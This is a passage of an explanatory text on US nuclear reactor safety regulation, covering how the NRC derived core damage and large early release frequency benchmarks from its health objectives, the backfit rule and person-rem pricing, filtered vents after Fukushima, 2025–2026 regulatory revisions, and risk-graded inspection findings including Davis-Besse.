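In May 1993 the staff gave up trying to define a large release, having concluded that any definition, combined with a frequency of 10⁻⁶, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Some gap was unavoidable. At one large release in a million reactor-years, neighbours would reach the prompt-death limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ only if the release killed half of the people living within a mile. Calculated releases are much less deadly. In the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five plants, one of the worst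 releases calculated for the Surry plant in Virginia gave each neighbour about a 3 percent chance of early death. If every large release were that bad, the guideline would be 17 times stricter than the objective. If "large" started at a release that killed one neighbour in 1,000, the factor would be 500.

The advisory committee agreed that work on defining a large release should end. A definition would either replace the health objectives with a stricter goal or, if it matched them, add nothing. The Commission stopped the work in June 1993.

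The 10⁻⁶ limit on large release frequency remained in use in the licensing of new designs. For its advanced boiling-water reactor, General Electric chose a dose threshold well below anything that would count as a large release, rather than defining the term. It argued that a design meeting the 10⁻⁶ limit for that dose also met it for large releases. Under a 2012 Commission decision, a new plant switches from the large release frequency to the measure that existing plants use by the time it first loads fuel.

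### Deriving the substitutes from the health objectives

That measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), came from the electricity industry, in a 1995 EPRI guide for plant owners. It counts releases of radioactive material that are "unscrubbed", meaning the material doesn't pass through water or filters that would trap much of it. The release must either bypass the containment or result from a containment failure that is large enough to let the contents out within an hour and occurs no later than four hours after the molten core breaches the reactor vessel. NRC staff adopted a looser definition, which covers any significant unmitigated release that occurs before people nearby have effectively evacuated and could cause early health effects.

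The connection with the prompt-death objective is a sum over all such releases:

Neighbour's yearly risk of early death = Σ (frequency of release *i*) × (chance that release *i* kills the neighbour)

To reduce the sum to one limit, NRC staff assumed that a single, very severe type of release dominates the risk. They took the chance of death from the Surry analysis and divided the objective by it. For cancer, they assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large, unmitigated release after people have evacuated. The release frequency then equals the core damage frequency. White reproduces the calculation:

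| | Early death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of death given the release | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Objective divided by that chance | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rounded down to | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |

White considers the assumptions extremely conservative. The 0.004 came from a release with an estimated frequency of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year that accounted for about 0.2 percent of Surry's cancer risk. The early-death figure is less extreme but also pessimistic. In White's table, the seven releases that contributed most to early-death risk had a combined frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and a neighbour's chance of early death if one occurred averaged 1.1 percent. With that mix of releases, Surry's LERF could rise to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ before the plant missed the objective.

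But a calculation that is pessimistic for Surry may not be for other sites. A LERF of 10⁻⁵ keeps a plant within the objective only if the average chance of death given a release stays below 5 percent, and a slow evacuation could raise it above that. In 1997 the advisory committee asked for an analysis of each site to check that the LERF value was appropriate.

The core damage benchmark has a weaker connection with health. The committee had proposed 10⁻⁴ in 1980, long before this derivation, and the 2007 appendix was written to show that the existing figures were acceptable. Without the rounding, the cancer objective would allow a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one accident every 20 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. More realistic assumptions would allow an even higher frequency. The 1990 study put Surry's core damage frequency at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year and a neighbour's risk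 of fatal cancer at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so an average core damage accident gave that neighbour roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of fatal cancer. With that risk per accident, Surry alone could have a core damage accident every 20 years and still meet the objective.

Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, wrote in 1997 that deriving a core damage frequency from the health objectives might give unacceptably large values. The figure of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs another justification, such as avoiding another accident like Three Mile Island even if nobody dies.

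The objectives also depend on the death rates on which they are based. White reports that the US rate of accidental death rose from 5 × 10⁻⁴ in 2016 to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the policy would therefore let reactors impose more risk. The cancer death rate fell from 2 × 10⁻³ in 1999 to 1.4 × 10⁻³ in 2022, which would tighten the other objective. The NRC has kept using the old rounded values, and the margin left by rounding down is larger than either change.

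### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The substitutes were used mainly in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998. The guide is for owners who want to change a plant's licensing terms, for example by testing a pump less often or keeping a diesel generator out of service for longer. In 1990 the Commission told the staff not to use the safety goals for specific licensing decisions. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains that once the staff began to use PRA for decisions about individual plants, they needed numerical guidelines consistent with the goals. The Commission tentatively agreed in 1997.

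The guide divides proposed changes into three regions according to how much they would increase risk. All figures are per reactor-year:

| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, normally without requiring the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
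| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

The invented plant from the first section has a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its owner wants to test the diesel generators less often, which would raise their chance of failure from 0.010 to 0.011. The accident sequence in which the grid, the diesels and the steam-driven pump all fail would then contribute 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The increase of 2 × 10⁻⁶ falls in the middle region, and the new total of 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ is low enough for the NRC to consider the request. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, LERF rises by 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is also in the middle region. The owner must still show that the plant keeps enough defence in depth and adequate safety margins.

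An owner whose plant has a core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴ per year or a large release frequency above 10⁻⁵ per year should propose changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same. So the goals became a way of deciding how much extra risk a plant could take on. The advisory committee supported this and wanted owners to be able to combine changes, so that a reduction in risk from one could offset an increase from another.

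Yearly averages can hide short periods of high risk, such as when several pieces of equipment are out of service at once. The committee gave the example of a core damage frequency of 10⁻² per reactor-year that lasts for one day. That day adds only 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the yearly average, although the frequency is 100 times the benchmark while it lasts. Risk during shutdowns can also be missed, because the industry's 2009 PRA standard, which the NRC cites in the third revision of the guide, covers CDF and LERF only while the reactor is producing power.

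### How existing plants compared

The 1990 study, NUREG-1150, was the NRC's successor to the *Reactor Safety Study*. It covered Surry, Zion, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, five plants that differ in reactor and containment design. The analysts carried each PRA through to health effects and had expert panels estimate quantities for which there was little evidence. They studied accidents that began inside the plant at all five sites, and also fires and earthquakes at Surry and Peach Bottom.

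For accidents that began inside the plant, all five met both health objectives. At Surry, the estimated risk of early death was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about a thirtieth of the limit, and the cancer risk was less than a thousandth of its limit. These results were based on the assumption that nearly everyone within 10 miles would evacuate. The mean core damage frequencies were much closer to the benchmark. They ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at Grand Gulf to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at Zion, where important pumps depended on one shared cooling-water system. Zion met the health objectives even with a core damage frequency three times the benchmark. Its owner later committed to changes that reduced the estimate. Jackson noted in 1997 that several operating plants were also above 10⁻⁴ in their owners' assessments.

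The NRC's 2012 State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses modelled a few important accident scenarios at Surry and Peach Bottom, mostly ones with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The models were more detailed than earlier ones and used newer physics and the sites' actual emergency plans. Each scenario was run with and without successful use of the plants' backup equipment. Even when the equipment was not used successfully, the releases were smaller and slower than earlier studies had assumed. The risk of early death was essentially zero, and the cancer risk was thousands of times lower than the NRC's objective.

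The comparison makes the plants look somewhat safer than they may be, because the objective limits the total risk from all accidents and the study covered only selected ones. If the results are broadly right, however, the health objectives hardly constrain large water-cooled reactors, and CDF and LERF are the measures that can still affect a decision.

### The revision that the Commission never issued

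From 1996 the advisory committee wanted to make the core damage benchmark a fundamental goal, equal in rank to the health objectives. Callan set out arguments for and against this. The public might understand such a goal more easily than a risk of death, and it would be less uncertain because it does not depend on what happens after the core melts. But some plants that met the health objectives would fail it, and a goal for core damage alone might suggest that containment mattered little.

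The derivation above supports the last concern. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ would meet the cancer objective even if its containment failed in every core damage accident. The prompt-death objective would be harder to meet, but based on the Surry figure, the plant could still meet it if one in six core damage accidents led to a large early release.

In June 2000 the Commission agreed to add CDF and LERF to the policy as substitutes for the health objectives and to delete the 10⁻⁶ guideline for large releases. It refused to make the prevention of core damage a qualitative goal. Travers submitted the new text in January 2001, with an added statement that the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". The Commission declined to issue it and asked for a more significant revision once the agency had made more progress in using risk information. According to the NRC's history, published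 in August 2025, the policy has not changed since 1986. It therefore still includes the large release guideline, which the staff abandoned in 1993, and not the CDF and LERF values that replaced it.

### Reactors without a core melt

CDF and LERF work as substitutes for the health objectives because large water-cooled reactors are similar enough that analysts know roughly what could escape from a melted core and when. In its 2007 study, the NRC warned that the same numbers may not suit other reactors. In a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, ceramic coatings hold the radioactive material inside tiny fuel particles, and overheating would tend to cause a gradual leak rather than a melt. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so "core melt" does not describe an accident.

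An analyst could count some other event, but the chances of death taken from Surry would not apply to it. A reactor with a twentieth of Surry's radioactive material could probably have fuel damage more often and pose the same risk to people nearby. The limit on containment failure also loses its meaning if a design relies on fuel coatings instead of a leaktight building. The Commission anticipated part of this problem in 1990, when it allowed the subsidiary objectives to differ between classes of reactor.

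New substitutes would have to come from the same backward calculation, which needs Level 3 results for the type of reactor in question. The 2007 study found few, if any, such results for reactors not cooled by water. Deriving new substitutes would therefore require the full health analysis they were meant to avoid, at least once for each technology. White proposes classifying substitutes by what they measure and stating the assumptions behind each, because the same frequency can represent very different risks in different reactors.

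## Adequate protection, the backfit rule and the price of a person-rem

Most American reactors received their licences decades ago, so the NRC improves safety partly by ordering changes, called backfits, to plants it has already approved. Under US law, owners must make some backfits whatever they cost, but the NRC can order others only if the benefit justifies the expense. The safety goals mainly affect the second group.

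### Protection that does not depend on cost

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, Congress left the agency to use its technical expertise to decide what the phrase means in practice. The agency treats "adequate protection" as equivalent to "no undue risk", which is no more precise.

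Another part of the Act allows the agency to set rules that minimise danger to life or property. This power is much broader, because almost any plant could be made a little safer. The Act does not state whether the agency may consider cost when it uses either power, and in the 1980s the question went to court.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered so many changes that plant owners complained of spending heavily for little gain in safety. In 1985 the Commission adopted a stricter backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, which required the staff to analyse the safety gain and the cost before imposing a change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had long criticised the agency, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit.

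In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument but also struck down the rule. The judges held that the NRC must secure adequate protection without regard to cost, and may weigh cost only when requiring more than that. Adequate protection did not have to mean zero risk. The 1985 text was so vague that the staff could have used it to weigh cost even when deciding what adequate protection required, and the judges suspected that the Commission had intended this.

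The Commission issued a new version of the backfit rule in 1988 with three exceptions. The NRC does not have to show that a change is worth its cost if the change brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements, if it is necessary for adequate protection, or if the agency is redefining what level of protection is adequate. Cost can still affect how the owner makes the change. If two pumps would both provide adequate protection, the owner can normally buy the cheaper one.

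The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, objecting that the exceptions meant little while the NRC refused to define adequate protection, since the agency could avoid an expensive order by deciding that existing protection was adequate. In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule, accepting that the NRC could define adequate protection case by case, using technical judgment instead of a formula.

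The two rulings made the boundary of adequate protection very important but did not define it numerically, so an owner cannot calculate which side of it a proposed change falls on.

### The dispute over tying adequate protection to the goals

The safety goals could have supplied that number. In February 1989 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed an indirect connection between the goals and adequate protection. A plant that complied with the regulations would still count as adequately protecting the public, but the regulations themselves would be adequate only if the plants licensed under them, as a class, met the goals. The committee understood that the staff instead saw the goals as an aspiration that plants would not necessarily reach. The committee repeated its view in October.

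The Commission rejected the proposal in 1990. It called adequate protection "a case by case finding" based on a particular plant and site and on the whole body of regulations. The safety goals were for more general use, so the Commission saw no need to define adequate protection or connect it to the goals.

The committee had a strong point. If a plant is adequately safe because it follows the rules, something other than the rules has to show that the rules are good enough, and the Commission's position includes no such check. But tying adequate protection to the safety goals would have had drawbacks. Owners could have cited a favourable PRA as evidence that the law required nothing more, even though the Commission considered PRA results too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. A goal that the Commission had adopted as a target could also have become a legal minimum, to be met regardless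 of cost.

In a 1997 memorandum, the Commission stated that compliance with its requirements is presumed to provide adequate protection. But if an unforeseen hazard appears, or a known one turns out to be substantially more likely, the NRC can order an owner to do more than the regulations require.

### How large a gain is substantial

A backfit that goes beyond adequate protection must bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public, or of the common defence and security, and that increase must justify the backfit's costs. A cheap change with a tiny benefit therefore does not qualify, even if the benefit exceeds the cost.

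The Commission has explained "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree" but has never set a threshold. It said in 1993 that the wording was flexible enough to allow qualitative arguments. For reactors, however, the staff normally use a chart from the NRC's 1995 guidelines on regulatory analysis, which is based on the safety goals. An analyst estimates how much the change would reduce the core damage frequency (CDF), and how likely the containment is to fail early or be bypassed once the core is damaged:

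| Reduction in CDF per reactor-year | Chance of early containment failure below 0.1 | Chance of early containment failure above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Estimate costs and benefits, as a priority | Estimate costs and benefits, as a priority |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Managers decide whether to continue | Estimate costs and benefits |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Normally stop | Managers decide whether to continue |
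| Below 10⁻⁶ | Stop | Stop |

Under the guidelines, analysts should include fires, earthquakes and other external hazards where information exists. Because some estimates for these hazards are very uncertain, analysts should supplement the numbers with qualitative judgment.

The chart makes it difficult to order changes at plants whose CDF is already low. A plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ cannot reach the top row, since even eliminating all core damage accidents would reduce the frequency by only 5 × 10⁻⁵. The Zion plant, whose estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the 1990 study, could have reached it. So although the safety goals do not define the minimum level of safety, they help to determine when the NRC stops seeking further improvements.

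The chart also works poorly for improvements to the containment alone. They do not prevent core damage, so they do not reduce CDF, however much radioactive material they would keep inside. The guidelines allow containment performance to be considered separately, and an office director can decide that the screening criteria do not apply.

### From $1,000 to $5,200

Once a proposal passes the screening, analysts compare its cost with the harm it would avert. To do this, they need a price for radiation dose, in dollars per person-rem.

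In 1975 the NRC adopted an interim price of $1,000 per person-rem for deciding how far plants should reduce their routine releases. The Commission used the same figure for accidents in its 1983 trial policy and said it should rise with inflation. The steering group that evaluated the policy concluded in 1985 that $1,000 was high enough to cover property damage outside the plant as well as harm to health.

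In 1995 the agency derived a new price for the health effects alone and began to count property damage separately. The formula is:

Value of a person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of death per rem

The value of a "statistical life" is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is $9 million. Economists estimate such amounts from, for example, the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

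| Year | Value of a statistical life | Risk per rem | Value of a person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Not used | Not used | $1,000 |
| 1995 | $3 million | About 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $2,000, after rounding |
| 2022 | $9 million, in 2014 dollars | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | $5,200, in 2014 dollars |

Unlike the 2022 risk figure, which covers deaths from cancer, the 1995 figure also included non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects. The price of a person-rem rose because the value of a statistical life tripled. The price had also stayed at $2,000 for 27 years while consumer prices almost doubled, so inflation alone would have raised it to about $3,800.

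Multiplying a total dose by one fixed price makes sense only under the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose and even the smallest dose adds some risk. Whether 10,000 people receive 1 rem each or 100,000 people receive 0.1 rem each, the total is 10,000 person-rem and the formula predicts 5.8 deaths. If doses below some threshold were harmless, the second group might have no deaths at all. An accident can expose many people to small doses, so the choice of model can determine whether a backfit appears worthwhile.

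### Pricing an invented upgrade

The invented plant from the first section has a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Of this, 2 × 10⁻⁵ comes from accidents in which the grid, the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump all fail. Suppose the NRC wants the owner to add a generator of a different make, in a separate building, for $3 million. The new generator would cut the chance of losing all the generators from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. These accidents would then contribute only 4 × 10⁻⁶, lowering the plant's CDF by 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

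The containment fails in one in ten core damage accidents, so the proposal falls in the second row of the chart, on the line between the two columns. Suppose the managers let it continue.

If an average core damage accident at this plant would give the surrounding population a total of 300,000 person-rem, the health benefit per year is:

1.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 300,000 person-rem × $5,200 ≈ $25,000

The plant has 30 years left to run. NRC analysts discount future benefits, usually at 7 percent a year and again at 3 percent to see whether the answer changes. At 7 percent, 30 years of health benefits are worth about $310,000 today, and at 3 percent about $490,000. Either amount is far below $3 million.

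Property damage makes a much larger difference. If an average accident would cost $10 billion in cleanup, lost property and the loss of the plant, preventing it is worth another $160,000 a year. The total benefit is then about $2.3 million at a 7 percent discount rate and $3.6 million at 3 percent, so the new generator passes the cost test at 3 percent but not at 7 percent. Using the old price of $2,000 per person-rem would not change either result.

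An upgrade that eliminated every core damage accident at this plant would avert 15 person-rem a year, a health benefit worth only about $1.5 million over 30 years at a 3 percent discount rate. The low estimated frequency of accidents limits what the NRC can require, so the test's reliability depends on the PRA that produced the estimate.

### The filtered vents

The largest test of these rules came after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. At the time, 31 American reactors had similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. These are small for the power of the reactor, so steam and hydrogen from a damaged core can quickly raise the pressure inside. Operators can open a vent to relieve the pressure and protect the containment, but this also releases radioactive material. A filter, typically a large tank of water through which the gas bubbles, would trap most of that material.

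In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners to have reliable vents. It considered them necessary for adequate protection, so nobody had to show that they were worth the money. These vents only had to help prevent core damage.

In November the staff asked the Commission what to require of the vents after a core had melted. Making them strong enough for those conditions would cost about $2 million per reactor, or about $15 million with a filter. The staff recommended the filter, although the cost exceeded the benefits they could quantify.

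The staff based their case on defence in depth. If the core melted in one of these reactors, the containment was quite likely to fail, so public safety depended heavily on preventing the melt. The staff also cited the uncertainty of the risk estimates, especially for external hazards and for accidents at several reactors on one site. Operators might open a filtered vent sooner, since they would have less reason to fear the release. Several European countries had already installed such filters.

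The industry replied that a filter helps only if the gas passes through it. Molten fuel can burn through the steel wall of a Mark I containment and let the gas escape another way. EPRI found that pumping water onto the molten fuel and controlling the vents carefully could hold back much of the radioactive material without a separate filter. The advisory committee also preferred to set a performance standard and let each owner decide how to meet it. Republican members of Congress objected that the staff were using qualitative arguments to get around an unfavourable calculation.

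A rough estimate shows why the calculation was so unfavourable. With a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 25 years left to run, a reactor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident in which the filter might help. To be worth $15 million, the filter would have to avert $30 billion of harm in that accident, even without discounting. If the true frequency were ten times higher, $3 billion would be enough. The Fukushima accident gave the staff good reason to doubt that their estimates were accurate to within a factor of ten, but a test based on a single best estimate does not account for that uncertainty.

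In March 2013 the Commission required vents that would work after a core melt, but not filters. It told the staff to study other ways of reducing releases as a possible basis for a rule, and to ask for guidance on when they could rely on qualitative factors. By 2015 the staff had calculated that, with or without a filter, the risk of cancer to people living near these reactors was less than a tenth of the 1986 health objective. They stopped arguing for filters and proposed a narrower rule. In August 2015 the Commission decided that no rule was necessary.

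The health objective was never a regulation, but it became a strong argument against a new requirement for filters. The argument is persuasive if filters are meant only to prevent cancer deaths, but much weaker if they are also meant to keep land habitable, because the health objectives do not measure contamination.

### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that in March 2026 officials still expected to meet the final deadline of 23 November.

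The NRC can repeal a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection without lowering the level of safety that the law guarantees. In April 2026, for example, it repealed a 2009 requirement that designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) quotes the explanation that the rule did not have "to be imposed for adequate protection".

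In September 2026 the NRC proposed a 339-page rule on reactor licensing and oversight. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists changes including a graded approach to earthquake design, less reporting of non-emergency events, and an update to how the agency "establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which covers backfits. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the proposal would maintain strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints. SEJ's *A 'Wholesale Revision' Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Canary Media, describes the proposal as the newest of several dozen rulemakings under the order.

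A small change to the backfit rule could have large effects. If the NRC had to show a larger gain before ordering an improvement, existing plants could keep their present level of risk even as better equipment became available. A lower threshold would let the NRC order more improvements, but it would also bring back some of the owners' complaints from the early 1980s.

The rule is not yet final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date, four months after the order's deadline. It also lists a separate rule to rescind functions of the advisory committee, which for decades argued for a closer link between the regulations and the safety goals.

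Supporters of nuclear power have reservations too. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, believes that many of the summer's proposals would make licensing more effective and efficient, but wants the NRC to add "guardrails" so that plants continue to provide adequate protection. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that the revisions must not damage public confidence in the agency's independent oversight.

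### Dropping the duty to keep doses low

The order also criticized how the NRC treats small radiation doses. It described the linear no-threshold model and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) as flawed, and told the NRC to reconsider both. In its July 2026 proposal, the agency kept the model as the basis for its dose limits but dropped ALARA.

In a year, a worker may receive no more than 5 rem, and a member of the public no more than 0.1 rem from a licensed facility. Below those limits, ALARA required the operator to reduce doses further where this was practical. It played roughly the same role for radiation doses as the cost test does for backfits, requiring improvements beyond the minimum when they were worth the expense.

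The NRC (2026) argued when announcing the proposal that ALARA as a separate expectation "can lead to additional costs and complexity without a measurable safety benefit". It also said that its dose limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with protective measures becoming stricter as a worker's possible dose approached the limit (McDermott, 2026). Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks companies designing new ones could move faster because the requirements would be clearer.

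The proposed rule would make the dose limit for workers more flexible. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year, provided that the five-year average stayed below the annual limit. Operators currently need an exemption to allow this. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also mentions "higher public dose and effluent thresholds". These thresholds may trigger particular duties rather than limit exposure, but raising them could still allow somewhat larger releases.

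One objection is that doses could rise toward the limits. The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's own practices to prevent this. Those practices may well last at existing plants, which have spent decades developing procedures and installing equipment to keep doses low. A company designing a new reactor has no such practices in place, and it could save money by using less shielding.

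The agency's decision to keep the linear no-threshold model strengthens this objection. If every dose carries some risk, a dose just below the limit is nearly as harmful as one just above it. At the NRC's figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ per rem, a worker who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 12 percent. Few workers come near that total today, partly because of ALARA. The NRC could have avoided the tension by adopting a threshold, as critics of the model want, but it would then have needed evidence that small doses are harmless. It would also have undermined its method for pricing a person-rem.

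For people living near a plant, the dose limit is much looser than the 1986 safety goals. A dose at the limit, 0.1 rem in one year, adds a cancer risk of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 29 times the cancer objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The objective, however, applies to the average resident within 10 miles, who would receive far less than the most exposed person. A separate federal standard sets a lower limit of 0.025 rem for most exposures from nuclear power operations, but even that dose corresponds to seven times the objective. The NRC's numerical guides for applying ALARA to reactor releases are much closer to the objective. They call for designs that keep any individual's yearly whole-body dose below 0.003 rem from liquid releases and 0.005 rem from gases, which correspond to risks of about 2 and 3 in a million.

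The radiation proposal is also not final. Its comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the September timeline gives 17 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

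## Grading inspection findings by their effect on core damage frequency

NRC inspectors regularly find faults at operating plants, from incomplete records to pumps that would not have started in an accident. Since April 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process, the agency has graded many of these faults by how much they raised the plant's core damage frequency (CDF). The grade determines how much extra inspection follows. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the process replaced assessments with a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective.

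At least two NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant, and specialists visit from regional offices. Not every fault they find counts against the owner. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a "performance deficiency" exists only if the owner failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. Inspectors set aside minor deficiencies and put the rest through the significance determination process, which gives each one a colour. Faults in security, emergency planning or radiation protection may not affect CDF, so the NRC grades them by other criteria.

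### From a failed pump to a colour

For faults in reactor equipment, analysts calculate:

Increase in CDF = (CDF with the fault − normal CDF) × fraction of a year that the fault lasted

In the invented plant from the first section, the accident sequence in which the grid, the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump all fail contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, because the pump normally fails only 4 times in 100. Suppose the pump fails its monthly test because a badly fitted seal let its oil leak out. While the pump could not run, the sequence contributed 25 times as much, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, an increase of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. Nobody knows when the oil ran too low, so the analysts assume it happened 15 days ago, halfway between tests. Multiplying the increase by the fraction of a year it lasted gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 15/365, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the finding Yellow.

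| Colour | Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Time the example pump is broken | NRC response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | Under 18 hours | Normal inspection; the owner corrects the fault |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 18 hours to 7.6 days | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 to 76 days | Broader extra inspection, including whether similar faults exist elsewhere in the plant |
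| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Over 76 days | Plant-wide inspection and an improvement plan |

The boundaries for the large early release frequency (LERF) are ten times lower than those for core damage frequency, and a finding receives the more serious of the two resulting colours. LERF can therefore change the colour only if more than one in ten of the added core damage accidents would lead to a large early release.

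A finding's grade depends on how long the fault lasts as well as on the fault itself. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an operator at Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, who mistakenly disabled one of two emergency cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. The operator restored the system after four minutes, and the finding was graded Green. At Catawba 2, a ventilation fault in one diesel generator's room lasted 274 days, and the finding was graded White.

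Several White findings together can bring the same response from the NRC as one Yellow. The NRC places each reactor in one of five performance categories, and a reactor in the lowest may not operate. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the highest category and five in the second. The agency does not normally fine owners for faults it grades this way, but it may if a violation was wilful or had actual consequences for public safety.

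### The cavity at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube that passes through the steel lid, or head, of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. Next to it they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, it would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident, and the core would probably have melted if the emergency systems had also failed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the auditing arm of Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

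The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the chain reaction. FirstEnergy, the owner, estimated that the tube had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the head and clogged air monitors but did not realise what these could mean. The agency inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

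A few months earlier, the NRC had estimated the risk of letting the plant run. After another plant found cracks around its tubes, the agency asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date of 16 February, based partly on a PRA calculation. They put the chance of a tube breaking off and causing a loss-of-coolant accident at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an increase in CDF of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The NRC reported an added probability of core damage of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the seven extra weeks, although its yearly figure works out to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ over that period.

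Nuclear engineers advising GAO found that this estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion of the head, and that the staff had not analysed its uncertainty. Earlier staff figures for the increase, reproduced by NIRS (2002), a group that opposes nuclear power, ranged from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, spanning White, Yellow and Red. Even the estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was five times the largest increase that the NRC normally considers under Regulatory Guide 1.174. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

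The agency had known that this kind of corrosion was possible. A 1994 internal memo concluded that a leaking crack would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head, and so was not a short-term problem. When workers found the cavity, the tube had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

### Nearly 15 months to a Red finding

The cavity was difficult to grade because PRAs did not model how a reactor vessel might corrode. They included a large break in the cooling system as an initiating event with a fixed frequency, which the NRC's model of Davis-Besse set at 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The model did not connect that frequency with acid on the vessel head. Five months after grading began, an NRC task force found that the staff still had not graded the cavity. Some staff members thought the agency had come to rely too much on risk information and too little on deterministic methods.

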